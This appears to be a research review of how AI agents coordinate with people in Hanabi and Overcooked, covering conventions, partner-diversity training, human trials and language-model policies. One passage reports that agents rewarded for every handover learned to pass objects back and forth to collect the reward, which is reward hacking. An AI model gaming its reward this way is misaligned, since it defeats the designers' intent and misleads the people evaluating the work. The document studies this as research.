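Rule-based agents that play a card only when they are certain it is playable are an easy baseline to beat. Fukushima and Puphal compared people with off-belief learning (OBL) agents. Level 1 OBL agents interpret hints almost literally, and agents at later levels infer more from them. The agents' convention gap in self-play rises from 1.6 points at level 1 to 12.4 at level 2 and 21.7 at level 5.

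Level 5 averages 24.16 points when paired with a copy of itself, well above the human pairs' 18.52, but its gap is smaller than their 26.2. Stronger play therefore doesn't explain the humans' larger gap. The difference also varies across the game, and people and agents use very similar conventions in the most common situations.

The main convention that humans and Level 5 share is to play a card as soon as the partner points to it with a colour hint, even though the player often doesn't know its rank. Going by the literal hints alone, 41% of Level 5's plays of this kind would fail, but fewer than 1% do. These plays produce three quarters of its total gap. The gap for such plays is almost identical for humans (40.9 points) and Level 5 (40.3). Roughly, both treat a colour hint as meaning "play this card", even though OBL agents learn without human games.

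The largest difference involves what Fukushima and Puphal call indirect reference, in which a hint points to one card but tells the partner to play another. Suppose Bob has a card that he knows is red, and has since drawn a new card. The red stack is empty. Alice now hints "2", pointing to the red card. Literally, the hint tells Bob that this card is a red 2, which he can't play yet. But Alice used a hint token on it, so Bob may conclude that he also holds the red 1, which must be played first. If the two have agreed that such a hint refers to the newest card, he plays that card without any hint about it. Players on Hanab.live call this kind of move a finesse.

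| Plays right after a hint about a different card | Share of human plays | Human gap | Share of level 5's plays | Level 5's gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour hint | 2.64% | +61.3 | 0.28% | +13.7 |
| Rank hint | 1.33% | +41.1 | 0.19% | +10.3 |

In the 193 most striking human plays, people played a card that no hint had ever pointed to, right after a colour hint about other cards. Going only by the literal information available, 70% of these plays should have failed, but fewer than 6% did. Level 5 almost never tries such a play.

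A likely reason is that each OBL level interprets a hint as if the level below had given it. If no lower level uses a hint about one card to mean another, the next level is unlikely to learn to read or give hints that way. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that such a hierarchy may be unable to express indirect reference at all. They also found that deeper reasoning alone doesn't explain the human pattern.

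These plays make up about 4% of the human total, or slightly less than one per game. An experienced player teamed with level 5 might therefore see it ignore such a message about once a game. Participants in the 2025 experiment rated OBL agents highly, but most had little experience with Hanabi and probably never sent such a message.

An agent can also read too much into a hint. When Fukushima and Puphal paired level 5 with level 1, level 5 kept playing cards that level 1 had given a colour hint about, and these plays failed 13% of the time instead of about 1%. The pair averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that level 1 scores with a copy of itself. Level 1 needed a partner that took its hints more literally, even though level 5 is a much stronger player when paired with a copy of itself. A human expert who treats every hint from an agent as a signal to play can make the same mistake.

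### What happens when a convention is blocked

A large gap shows that players rely on something beyond the literal hint, but it doesn't show how many points this earns them. To measure that, Fukushima and Puphal blocked the level 5 agent whenever it was about to play a card in a chosen situation, so it took its next-best action instead. The agents played the same 1,000 decks with and without the block.

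Forbidding any common play disrupts a game, even if the play isn't based on a convention, so the experiment needed a control in which the program blocked plays just as often but at random. Only the loss beyond that caused by random blocking counts as the effect of losing the convention.

The situation that contributed most to the gap accounted for 12.6% of level 5's plays, with a gap of about 57 points. Blocking it lowered the score by 0.39 points per game, compared with 0.27 for blocking plays at random. The 0.12-point difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.25 to a gain of 0.01. Eight situations were tested one at a time, and blocking any of them did not lower the score clearly more than random blocking did.

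The agents partly worked around the blocks. When the program stopped them from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, they made many of the same plays a turn later, and these succeeded just as often. This block covered many more plays and lowered the average score from 24.10 to 22.07. Forbidding the agents to play such cards until they had learned more than the colour lowered the average score by 5.77 points.

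Blocking all eight situations together also removed many of the alternatives. It lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each situation separately add up to only 0.77. A convention can therefore account for much of the gap and still be easy to replace, as long as players can convey the same meaning another way.

The agents couldn't retrain after losing their usual plays, so these figures probably overstate the long-term loss. The experiment also can't measure the value of indirect reference, because level 5 uses it too rarely for blocking it to make any difference. The gap between people and agents is largest for indirect reference, but nobody knows how many points it earns people.

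### Players who learned the same system

The human games on Hanab.live don't represent people in general, because the H-Group plays there, publishes its conventions, including the finesse, and teaches them to new players. Fukushima and Puphal repeated their analysis on 1,858 games collected separately for the benchmark *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). The overall gap was 27.6 points, and the pattern across situations was nearly the same (a correlation of 0.97). But these games come from the same website and exclude the lowest scores, so they confirm the result only for this community.

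Its members need little practice together. Pairs who played together only once in the data, with at most two games per player, still had a gap of 22.1 points, about the same as level 5 with its own copy. Both players had apparently learned the system before they met, so they could read a stranger's hints. This is a different kind of zero-shot coordination from the kind OBL is designed for, in which partners share only the rules of the game.

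Casual players may have a much smaller gap, or rely on other conventions. In *the depth of hanabi*, Chen (2023) recalls learning the game at a summer maths camp, where players had little strategy beyond playing cards from left to right, taking a hint to mean "play all", and a rough version of the finesse. Will, a player who blogs about Hanabi, reports that many people call conventions cheating because the rules restrict what teammates may tell each other. An agent that learned to expect a finesse from everyone would misread these players, just as level 5 misreads level 1.

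## Overcooked since 2021: training with varied partners and kitchens

A designer rarely knows what habits an agent's future partners will have. Carroll's team dealt with this in 2019 by training with a human proxy, which requires recordings of people playing the same game. Since 2021, many Overcooked researchers have instead trained agents with a range of simulated partners, hoping that an agent that can work with all of them can also work with a person. Newer methods also vary the kitchen or use partners that adapt to the agent.

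### Early and late copies as partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced fictitious co-play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They first train several self-play agents from different random seeds and save copies of each one early, midway and late in its training. An early copy may wander about and rarely finish a soup, while a late copy is skilled. They then freeze all the copies and train one new agent, which gets a random partner from this pool $\mathcal{P}$ in each game. The new agent's policy $\pi$ maximises its average reward across the pool:

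$$J_{\text{FCP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_p \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[J(\pi, \pi_p)\right]$$

The different seeds expose the agent to different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise around Coordination Ring, and the early copies expose it to weak partners. An agent that always waits for its partner to serve the soup, as some of the 2019 agents did, would score almost nothing with an early copy, so it has to learn to serve the soup itself.

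In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) retrained several older methods. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, self-play agents averaged 158 points with their own copies but only 32 with agents from separate training runs. Fictitious co-play agents, which train with a pool of partners, averaged less with their own copies (103) but did no worse with agents from separate runs (107).

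In the 2021 trial, people scored higher with the fictitious co-play agent than with self-play agents or an agent trained with a human proxy, and they preferred it as a partner. The result was important because the agent had learned without human data. The method has since become a standard baseline, and newer methods usually beat it. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas and colleagues had people play with agents trained by four methods, and the fictitious co-play agent scored lowest in both kitchens.

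A half-trained network is also a poor substitute for a human beginner, because it can react instantly even if it hasn't learned what plates are for, whereas a beginner knows what to do but presses the keys late. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) therefore train agents with partners that have human-like limits. These partners take about 140 to 190 milliseconds to respond to what they see and don't notice small changes in speed or angle. In a spacecraft-landing game, agents trained with them did as well with unfamiliar simulated partners as the best agents from other methods.

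### Widening the pool

Training runs with different seeds can still produce similar partners. Maximum-entropy population training discourages this by giving the partners a bonus for variety while they train. If $\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid s)$ is the average of all the partners' action probabilities in state $s$, the reward at each step becomes

$$r + \alpha H\left(\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid s)\right)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the measure of spread that Siu's team applied to Hanabi agents, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is large when different partners favour different actions in the same situation. It is also large when every partner acts at random, so $\alpha$ has to be small enough that making soup still pays better.

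Another method, GAMMA, generates new partners. It trains a network to compress a player's recorded behaviour into a short list of numbers and reproduce the behaviour from that list. New numbers then produce partners that weren't in the recordings.

A larger pool can still miss most of the possible conventions. Kang and colleagues show this with a task in which four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different goal. There are 24 ways to assign four agents to four goals, so if each training run settles on one, a pool built from ten runs covers fewer than half. Out of a possible 1,000 points, self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies and 77 with agents from other runs. Fictitious co-play raised the score with agents from other runs only to 236, and the maximum-entropy method and GAMMA scored lower.

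### Varying the kitchen

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues took a different approach in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Their agent trains only with a copy of itself, but in a great many kitchens. A program generates them by moving the onions, pots and serving counter and by turning the layout around. If $m$ is a kitchen drawn from this set $\mathcal{M}$, the agent maximises

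$$J_{\text{CEC}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\left[J(\pi, \pi; m)\right]$$

A habit that only works in one layout, such as always turning right after picking up a soup, earns little reward across thousands of layouts, so the agent has to learn more general skills, such as finding a free pot or getting around someone who is in the way. These skills carried over to human partners, although the agent had never played with anyone but itself. This fits the finding by Gessler's team that most of the difficulty in the original kitchens comes from unfamiliar situations.

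Agents trained this way still form conventions. Zhang and colleagues trained several and found that, when holding an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, some set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. In a simpler task, two agents had to stand on the same goal, out of two. Agents trained with many goal positions coped well with new positions, but their scores dropped with a new partner, much as in the lever game.

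### Varying both, and predicting what happens next

The obvious next step is to vary partners and kitchens together. Jha's team tried this, but didn't get good results with standard networks. Zhang and colleagues managed it with a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They trained six self-play agents across many kitchens and kept early, middle and late copies of each. They then trained a new agent with these frozen partners, again across many kitchens:

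$$J_{\text{CECP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M},\ \pi_p \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[J(\pi, \pi_p; m)\right]$$

They also gave the agent a prediction exercise. Its network summarises the game so far in a list of numbers, $z_t$. One part of the network uses $z_t$ to choose the agent's action, $a_t$. Another part uses $z_t$ and $a_t$ to predict the next state of the kitchen, $s_{t+1}$. The prediction error is

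$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\right]$$

and training maximises $J_{\text{CECP}} - \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the exercise counts.

The next state depends partly on the partner. If the partner is holding an onion and facing a pot, the agent can predict that the pot will soon hold one more onion only if it predicts that the partner will drop the onion in. The summary $z_t$ therefore has to contain information about how the partner behaves. Agents trained without this prediction exercise scored clearly lower with partners from separate runs. A different prediction exercise had also helped the Hanabi agents of Hu's team.

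The agent seems to learn roughly how skilled its partner is. A simple classifier given only $z_t$ predicted better than chance whether the partner was an early, middle or late copy, and its accuracy rose as the game went on. The agent also adjusted its play to the partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the top pot needs one more onion, the right pot needs two, and the agent is holding an onion next to the right pot. It tends to use the right pot and leave the rest to the partner if the partner is skilled, but otherwise tends to fill the top pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

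Zhang's team recruited 73 people on Prolific, a website for paid online studies. After a tutorial, each person played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. They played one game of 200 timesteps, half the usual length, with each of six agents in random order. The five rivals to the team's own agent came from fictitious co-play, the maximum-entropy method, cross-environment self-play, CoMeDi and PACE. CoMeDi also trains a deliberately varied pool, while PACE learns to recognise its partner's type. After each game, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 5, such as "The agent adapted to me when making decisions" and "The agent frequently got in my way".

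People scored significantly higher with the CECP agent than with any of the other five. They also rated it more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in their way. The result is more impressive because CECP and cross-environment self-play had not trained in the two test kitchens, while the other four methods had trained in the same kitchen where they were tested.

The trial doesn't show which part of the method people responded to, because nobody played with a version that lacked the prediction exercise. More varied training partners are an unlikely explanation. Zhang's team measured how much the agents in each pool disagreed about what to do in the same situation, where 0 means they all act alike. The average over the five original kitchens was 0.43 for CoMeDi, 0.34 for the maximum-entropy method, 0.31 for fictitious co-play and 0.30 for CECP. So the best partner for people, CECP, trained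 with the least varied pool by this measure, though in far more kitchens.

### Detours, roles and changing partners

Other recent methods keep the kitchen fixed and change the partner's behaviour in more deliberate ways.

Kang and colleagues produce varied partners by penalising them for approaching a chosen state $\tilde{s}$, for example one in which a cook stands in a particular corridor. The partner's reward becomes

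$$r - \frac{\alpha}{\lVert s - \tilde{s} \rVert + \epsilon}$$

where $\lVert s - \tilde{s} \rVert$ is the distance from the chosen state and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The partner still has to make soup, so it learns another way to do it, such as walking around the kitchen in the other direction. The main agent trains partly with its own copies and partly with these partners, and never learns which state a partner is avoiding. If avoiding a state would make cooking nearly impossible, such as the one where a cook picks up a plate, the program chooses it less and less often.

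Agents trained this way averaged 168 points in Counter Circuit with partners from separate runs of the same method. Without the detouring partners, the average fell to 38. In the task with four goals, the method scored 957 with partners from other runs, compared with 236 for fictitious co-play.

A partner that avoids a corridor still doesn't respond to the agent's habits as a person would. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, use partners that do. In their kitchen, a pair must make one of three salads without discussing which, and each salad needs an ingredient from both players. Training proceeds in levels:

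1. Level 0 players follow fixed policies, each committed to one salad.
2. Level 1 agents train with them, and learn to wait until the partner has shown which salad it is making.
3. The level 2 agent trains with frozen level 1 agents. If both players wait, nothing gets made, so it learns to start first.

In games with level 1 partners it hadn't trained with, the level 2 agent committed to a salad first about 80% of the time. Freezing each level before training the next also keeps two learners from developing conventions that work only between them. Agents that learned at the same time succeeded in every game with their training partners but in only 19% of games with others.

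TALENTS, the method in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, tries to recognise a partner's strategy during the game. It sorts recorded play by other agents into $K$ groups, each representing a strategy, and trains an agent that knows which group its partner comes from. With a new person, the agent has to guess. It gives each strategy $k$ a weight $w_k$, and after every move the person makes, it updates the weights in two steps:

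$$\tilde{w}_k \propto w_k\, e^{-\eta \ell_k}, \qquad w_k \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

The loss $\ell_k$ is high if strategy $k$ gave the move a low probability, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. The second step returns a little weight to every strategy. With four strategies and $\alpha = 0.04$, for example, no weight can fall below 1%, so the agent can quickly change its guess if the person changes approach. In simulation, a version without this step failed to adjust when its partner switched strategy halfway through a game.

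*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to adapt to its partner without sorting partners into types. The agent uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and learns from examples of agents responding well to partners with odd preferences, such as a cook that avoids picking up dishes. It takes the last five games with the same partner as input, so it can adapt from one game to the next without further training.

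Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, address kitchens where a team earns nothing until several players have each done their part in turn, which agents exploring at random rarely manage. They give an agent a bonus for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. This produces a pool of teams that cooperate in different ways. They then train the final agent with partners from that pool and reward it for steering the game towards the patterns of the highest-scoring teams. Unusually, some teams in their trial consisted of two people and one agent.

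### Did people prefer the agents they scored more with?

The table compares the human trials of these six methods.

| Method | People | Play with each agent | Rival agents | Score against rivals | Ratings against rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CECP | 73 | One game of 200 timesteps | 5 | Higher than all | More adaptive, less frustrating, less in the way |
| State blocking | 40 | Five one-minute games, each in a different kitchen | 6 | Highest in all five kitchens | Highest for coordination |
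| NestRL | 25 | Ten short episodes | 1 | Delivered in 79.6% of episodes, against 52.0% | More adaptive, but not significantly more proactive |
| TALENTS | 119 | One four-minute round | 2 | Higher than both | Higher fluency and trust than one of the two |
| Influence-based steering | 30 | Three games of 400 timesteps | 2 | Significantly higher than both in two of six settings | Generally favourable, without significance tests |
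| CooT | 36 | Eight rounds in one kitchen | 3 | Highest | Highest, and 18 of 36 chose it as the best partner |

In most of these trials, the agent with the highest score also got the best ratings. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, by contrast, people clearly preferred SmartBot although the researchers detected no difference in score. This may be partly due to differences between the games. In Overcooked, an agent that stands in the way both annoys its partner and slows the team down. Kang and colleagues counted collisions between the person and the agent, and the state-blocking agent had the fewest per delivery as well as the highest score and rating.

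But the link is loose when one looks beyond the winner. These are the averages from the trial by Wang and colleagues:

| Agent | Score | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | Chosen as best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| Maximum-entropy | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Imitation | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| HSP | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

The imitation agent copies recorded moves by other agents, and HSP trains with partners that have odd preferences. The imitation agent scored about 10 points more than HSP, but people rated it lower on both scales. It also scored almost as much as the maximum-entropy agent, but its collaboration rating was 1.4 points lower. People were evidently judging something besides the score, perhaps how much of the coordinating they had to do themselves.

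In the TALENTS trial, the new agent outscored GAMMA but did not get significantly higher ratings. The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. The degrees of freedom in their tests suggest that this left scores from about 86 people and ratings from about 64, so the trial could have missed a moderate difference in ratings.

Ratings of "adaptivity" are hard to interpret. In the CooT trial, only the CooT agent carried anything over from one round to the next, but its adaptivity rating was just 0.2 points higher than the maximum-entropy agent's. People rated the NestRL agent as far more adaptive than its rival (4.42 against 2.56), although in simulation its main strategy was to pick a salad first and let the partner follow. A partner who sees the agent reach for a tomato knows which salad to make. Teamwork may have felt smooth because the agent was easy to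 predict, and participants may have credited this to adaptation.

In Sheng and Paleja's trial of 30 people, ten played alone with each agent, and the other 20 formed ten pairs that each played with an agent. In Pipeline, a kitchen that needs a long chain of handovers, single players averaged 251 points with the new agent, 217 with the maximum-entropy agent and 174 with GAMMA. The corrected p-value for the comparison with GAMMA is 0.0039, the smallest this two-sided test can give with ten people, so all ten scored higher with the new agent. In the kitchens where the difference wasn't significant, ten people or pairs were too few to rule out a moderate gain or loss. The people who played in pairs reported trusting their human teammate more than any of the agents.

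People in the six trials often liked a newer learned agent better than an older one. None of the trials included a rule-based partner, so they can't show whether people would have liked a simple scripted one just as much.

### Cooperating, or working side by side

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas and colleagues define which handovers between players count as cooperation. They describe each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen, and its effects. Putting an onion on a counter has the effect "onion on counter", which is a precondition for the partner to pick it up. The two actions form an interdependence, which counts as constructive if the object ends up in a delivered soup and the players don't just pass it back and forth.

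In Forced Coordination, the player with the onions and plates can't reach the pots, so every soup requires four handovers: three onions and a plate. The number of constructive handovers correlated closely with the score, but this requirement makes the correlation less informative than it looks. Dividing the average number of constructive handovers by the average number of soups, at 20 points per soup, shows this. COLE is another method that trains with a pool of partners.

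| Agent playing with people | Forced Coordination: score | Handovers per soup | Counter Circuit: score | Handovers per soup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COLE | 57 | 4.0 | 76 | 0.5 |
| Maximum-entropy | 44 | 3.9 | 50 | 0.4 |
| HSP | 61 | 4.0 | 41 | 0.7 |
| Fictitious co-play | 35 | 4.0 | 23 | 0.9 |

In Forced Coordination, counting handovers is another way of counting soups. Counter Circuit is more informative because handovers are optional there. The team with the highest average score made about one useful handover for every two soups, and the team with the lowest average made the most handovers per soup. Teams with the COLE agent made more than three times as many useless handovers as useful ones.

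Even when an agent plays with a copy of itself, the score alone doesn't show how the team works. In Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both scored 120 in such games, but COLE made about ten constructive handovers and HSP fewer than two.

A low count doesn't prove that two players ignored each other. If one player fills a pot and the other serves the soup, they are dividing the work but may never pass anything across a counter. Keeping out of a partner's way is also cooperation, and the count doesn't include it. The stronger evidence is that the agents in Counter Circuit missed most of the openings people gave them.

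It is also unclear whether the newer agents cooperate with people or just work well alone. People said that the CECP agent got in their way less and frustrated them less, but this would also be true of an agent that cooked well alone on the other side of the kitchen. Counting handovers in the recorded games would help to show how much the agent cooperated.

Researchers can also reward agents for constructive handovers. When Biswas and colleagues added such a reward to three existing methods, the number of handovers rose during training and the task score stayed about the same. They haven't yet tested these agents with people. When Sheng and Paleja instead rewarded every handover in kitchens with three agents, some agents learned to pass objects back and forth to collect the reward. In Pipeline, the rewarded agents scored 48, compared with 105 for agents without any bonus. The rule that an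 object mustn't return to its giver is meant to prevent this.

### Short games, new players and chosen rivals

Most participants in these trials spent only a few minutes with each agent, which suits a test of zero-shot coordination but shows little about a longer partnership. Over time, people might learn to work around an agent's habits, as they learned to keep out of one corner in 2019, or find them more irritating. Agents that learn about their partner also need time. With simulated partners, CooT kept improving over roughly its first 15 games, but people played only eight rounds with it.

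Time pressure also varied. In Sheng and Paleja's trial, the game advanced only after every player had chosen an action. This prevents an agent from winning through speed alone, but it also removes much of what makes Overcooked hard. TALENTS instead kept the clock running and slowed its agents to a human pace.

Many participants were probably beginners. The CECP and TALENTS trials recruited paid workers online, and 23 of the 36 students in *Who is Helping Whom?* were unfamiliar with Overcooked. Skilled Overcooked players, who have settled routines for sharing a kitchen, might be harder to please, as the Hanabi experts were in 2021.

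The researchers also tested their own methods, which came out best overall in all six trials. They chose the rival agents and usually trained them too, so the comparisons could be unfair even if everyone acted in good faith. Kang and colleagues, for instance, tuned two settings of their method separately for each kitchen but kept each rival's method-specific settings the same across kitchens.

The NestRL trial compared NestRL with only one other agent, PACE, which had the lowest overall score of eight methods when Wang and colleagues ran simulations in other kitchens. PACE's success rate with adaptive partners rose from 56% to 83% when the NestRL researchers trained it in levels, as they had trained their own agent. NestRL's rate was 82%, and another rival reached 92%. The people in the trial played with PACE as originally trained, so the trial supports training in levels more than it supports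 the rest of NestRL's design.

An independent team could test all these agents in one longer trial, where participants would also play with experienced players and a rule-based partner. Developers mostly compare agents by cross-play with other agents, and it isn't clear how well this predicts results with people. Simmons and colleagues have designed a human trial to find out. A person and an agent will land a spacecraft together, with one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land it alone.

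## Teaching agents the conventions people already use

An agent trained with varied partners still has to work out its current partner's habits during the game or play in a way that suits every partner. In Hanabi, developers can teach an agent some human conventions in advance, because websites have recorded hundreds of thousands of human games and the H-Group publishes its conventions. Some researchers train agents to stay close to recorded human play, while others give a language model a written description of the conventions.

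### Points minus a penalty for unusual play

A model that imitates people learns their conventions along with their mistakes. RL removes the mistakes but can drift towards conventions that nobody uses. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, combine the two. Their agent tries to score points but pays a penalty for straying from a model of human play. In each situation, its policy $\pi$ should maximise

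$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_h(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the number of points the team can expect after move $a$, and $\pi_h(a)$ is the probability that the human model gives that move. The second sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the agent plays exactly like the model and grows as the agent favours moves that people rarely make. The best policy gives each move a probability proportional to $\pi_h(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$. In cooperative games, picking the single move with the highest $Q(a) + \lambda \log \pi_h(a)$ works better.

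The weight $\lambda$ sets how many extra points an unusual move must earn for the agent to choose it. Suppose a familiar hint leads to 18.0 points on average and people give it half the time, while an odd hint leads to 18.3 points but people give it only 1% of the time. The odd hint is 50 times rarer, so it must earn at least $\lambda \log 50 \approx 3.9\lambda$ extra points. It earns 0.3, so the agent gives it when $\lambda = 0.05$ (a threshold of about 0.2 points) but not when $\lambda = 0.1$ (0.39 points).

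The team's human model came from about 240,000 two-player games on the website Board Game Arena. It predicted 64% of people's moves in games it hadn't seen, and two copies of it averaged 19.72 points. They then built their agent in three steps:

1. **Model stronger players.** Copies of the human model looked ahead before each move, with values of $\lambda$ centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10, and the team trained a new model on 250,000 of the resulting games. Pairs set to the highest value averaged 21.81 points and pairs set to the lowest 22.66. A smaller penalty makes a stronger player that is less like a person, so the mixture covers a range of skill.
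2. **Train a partner for them.** An RL agent learned to play with the new model, with $\lambda = 0.1$. The small penalty discourages odd moves that work only because of some quirk in the model.
3. **Look ahead during play.** Before each move, the agent simulates how the game might continue, which helps it avoid blunders in situations that were rare in training. The penalty in this step keeps it close to its policy from step 2.

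### Two trials with people

For comparison, the team trained a "best response", an RL agent that learned to play with the original human model without any penalty. Carroll's team had built their human-aware Overcooked agent in much the same way.

In the first trial, 56 people each played one game with the regularised agent, one with the best response and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for over 500 hours. The order was random, and nobody knew which partner was which. The agents paused before moving so that their speed wouldn't give them away. The table gives average scores, where a game counts as 0 if the team lost its third life.

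| Participants | With a human expert | With the best response | With the regularised agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents outperformed the human experts. The overall averages have standard errors of about 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The differences between skill groups are more striking. Experts did very well with other experts, whose conventions they knew, but beginners scored over five points less with a human expert than with either agent. The agents had learned from an unfiltered mix of players, few of them experts.

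The trial provides little evidence that the penalty itself helps. The regularised agent's lead over the best response is only 0.45 points, and excluding the two newcomers reduces it to about 0.1.

In the second trial, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and earned $0.60 per point. They averaged 22.23 points with the regularised agent and 21.21 with the best response (p = 0.097), and reached a perfect 25 in 32% and 23% of games respectively (p = 0.058). These results favour the regularised agent but are not conclusive. The two agents also differ in all three steps, and the team couldn't collect enough games to test each step separately.

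### A partner for one player's clone

The team acknowledge that the method's main limitation is the number of human games it needs. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* describes Cyclone, an agent that Nicholas Kantack built using only 376 decisions from his own games, roughly as many as one player makes in a dozen games.

Cyclone needed so little data because Kantack chose by hand the 12 factors it uses to score each possible move, such as the chance that the move plays a playable card or discards a card the team can spare. The agent multiplies each factor by a weight, adds up the results and makes the move with the highest total. Suppose a card is certainly safe to discard but has a 50% chance of being playable. If a safe discard has a weight of 0.1 and a successful play has a weight of 1, discarding scores 0.1 and playing scores 0.5,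 so the agent plays the card.

Kantack first adjusted the weights to match his own decisions, and the best version matched his move 64% of the time. He then searched for the weights that scored highest when paired with this clone. The resulting partner puts more weight on discarding than the clone does, which Kantack thinks spares its teammate from discarding, and over six times as much on getting its teammate to play playable cards. It also avoids hints that point to a single unplayable card, which the clone gives freely, and relies less on single-card hints from its teammate.

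At a 2021 competition run by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, 21 people tried seven agents they had never played with. Cyclone won with an average of 16.5 points, about four more than an agent based on off-belief learning (OBL). This shows that a model of one person can help an agent play with others, though all the participants came from one competition and Kantack also consulted other players before choosing the factors.

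### Test partners trained on human games

Researchers can also use human games to train partners for testing agents. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* provides bots trained on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from Hanab.live, all by people using the H-Group's conventions. Researchers register an experiment in advance and get 1,000 games with the bots over the internet, but can't download them. These restrictions make it harder to tune an agent to the test.

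The designers first trained networks to imitate the recorded moves, but these networks were fragile. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player versions lost all three lives in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player versions in 66% and 76%. The designers then trained the networks further through self-play, penalising them for departing from the imitation. Afterwards the two-player bots almost never lost all their lives, and they still predicted 63% of human moves, 3 and 8 percentage points less than before. They also gave hints about as often as people do.

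Researchers may train their agents on only 3,079 of the games, 1,858 of which have two players. This was too few for the methods tested. In two-player games with the bots, an imitation model trained on the open games averaged 2.12 points, and a best response to that model averaged 19.41. With the full dataset, a best response reached 22.59. OBL level 4, which uses no human games, averaged 21.04. Fictitious co-play, which did well with people in Overcooked, averaged 14.01 even though its pool held 144 partners.

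The bots resemble people in the ways the designers measured, but the designers say the real validation would be games between the bots and people, which they leave to future work.

### Language models that choose each move

In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) let a person describe in a sentence how the agent should play, which takes far less data than a collection of games. At each step of training, a language model judges whether each available move fits the instruction. These judgements become a probability $p_{\text{LLM}}(a)$, and the RL agent learns to prefer moves with a high $Q(a) + \lambda \log p_{\text{LLM}}(a)$. This is the formula from human-regularised play, with a language model in place of the human model. People scored much better with the agents in Hanabi when they knew which instruction the agents followed.

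The language model could also play the game itself. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as Hanabi players. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with the paper's figure of about 18 to 23 for experienced people. When two different models played together, they scored between what each scored with a copy of itself, so their scores didn't collapse as those of self-play agents typically do with new partners. But the test counts points scored before a loss, which makes teams that take risks look better than they are.

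On the benchmark with human-trained bots, where a lost game scores zero, the language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43 points. Adding a description of the H-Group's conventions to the prompt raised the average to 9.91, but the median was still 0, so the model lost at least half its games. DeepSeek-R1 is now old, and choosing moves this way is slow and expensive because it requires a call to the model on every turn.

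### Programs that language models write

Chirra and colleagues avoid these calls by having a language model write the whole policy as a program before the game. They use coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files and running code. Each agent receives the rules and a simulator, but no solution strategies or internet access, and must write a program that cooperates well with programs written independently by others.

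The language model can't test this directly, since it never sees the other programs. For up to two hours, it writes a version of its program, runs it with a copy of itself, looks for failures and revises it. The model is told that a high self-play score is useful for finding bugs but isn't the goal. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote partner programs with other signalling habits, including some that moved at half speed, to test whether its program could work with them. Once the game starts, the program runs without the language model.

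In some Hanabi runs, the agents also received the first level of the H-Group's written conventions, with worked examples. One program, written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, implements these conventions in code. When the program receives a hint, it considers two readings, that the partner may want the card played or saved. If neither fits, it checks whether an earlier hint already pointed to a card that has to be played first, such as the red 2 before a red 3. If later events rule out the reading it chose, it falls back on the hint's literal information.

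### Two bots with the same conventions

Chirra's team tested the programs with the human-trained bots and with the Will-Hanabi bot. Members of the Hanabi community developed the Will-Hanabi bot, and the team set it to follow the same first-level conventions. The table gives average scores, with a lost game counted as 0.

| Policy | Own copy | Separate runs | Human-trained bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
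| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OBL level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable 5.1, unaided | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable 5.1, written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Astra, unaided | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
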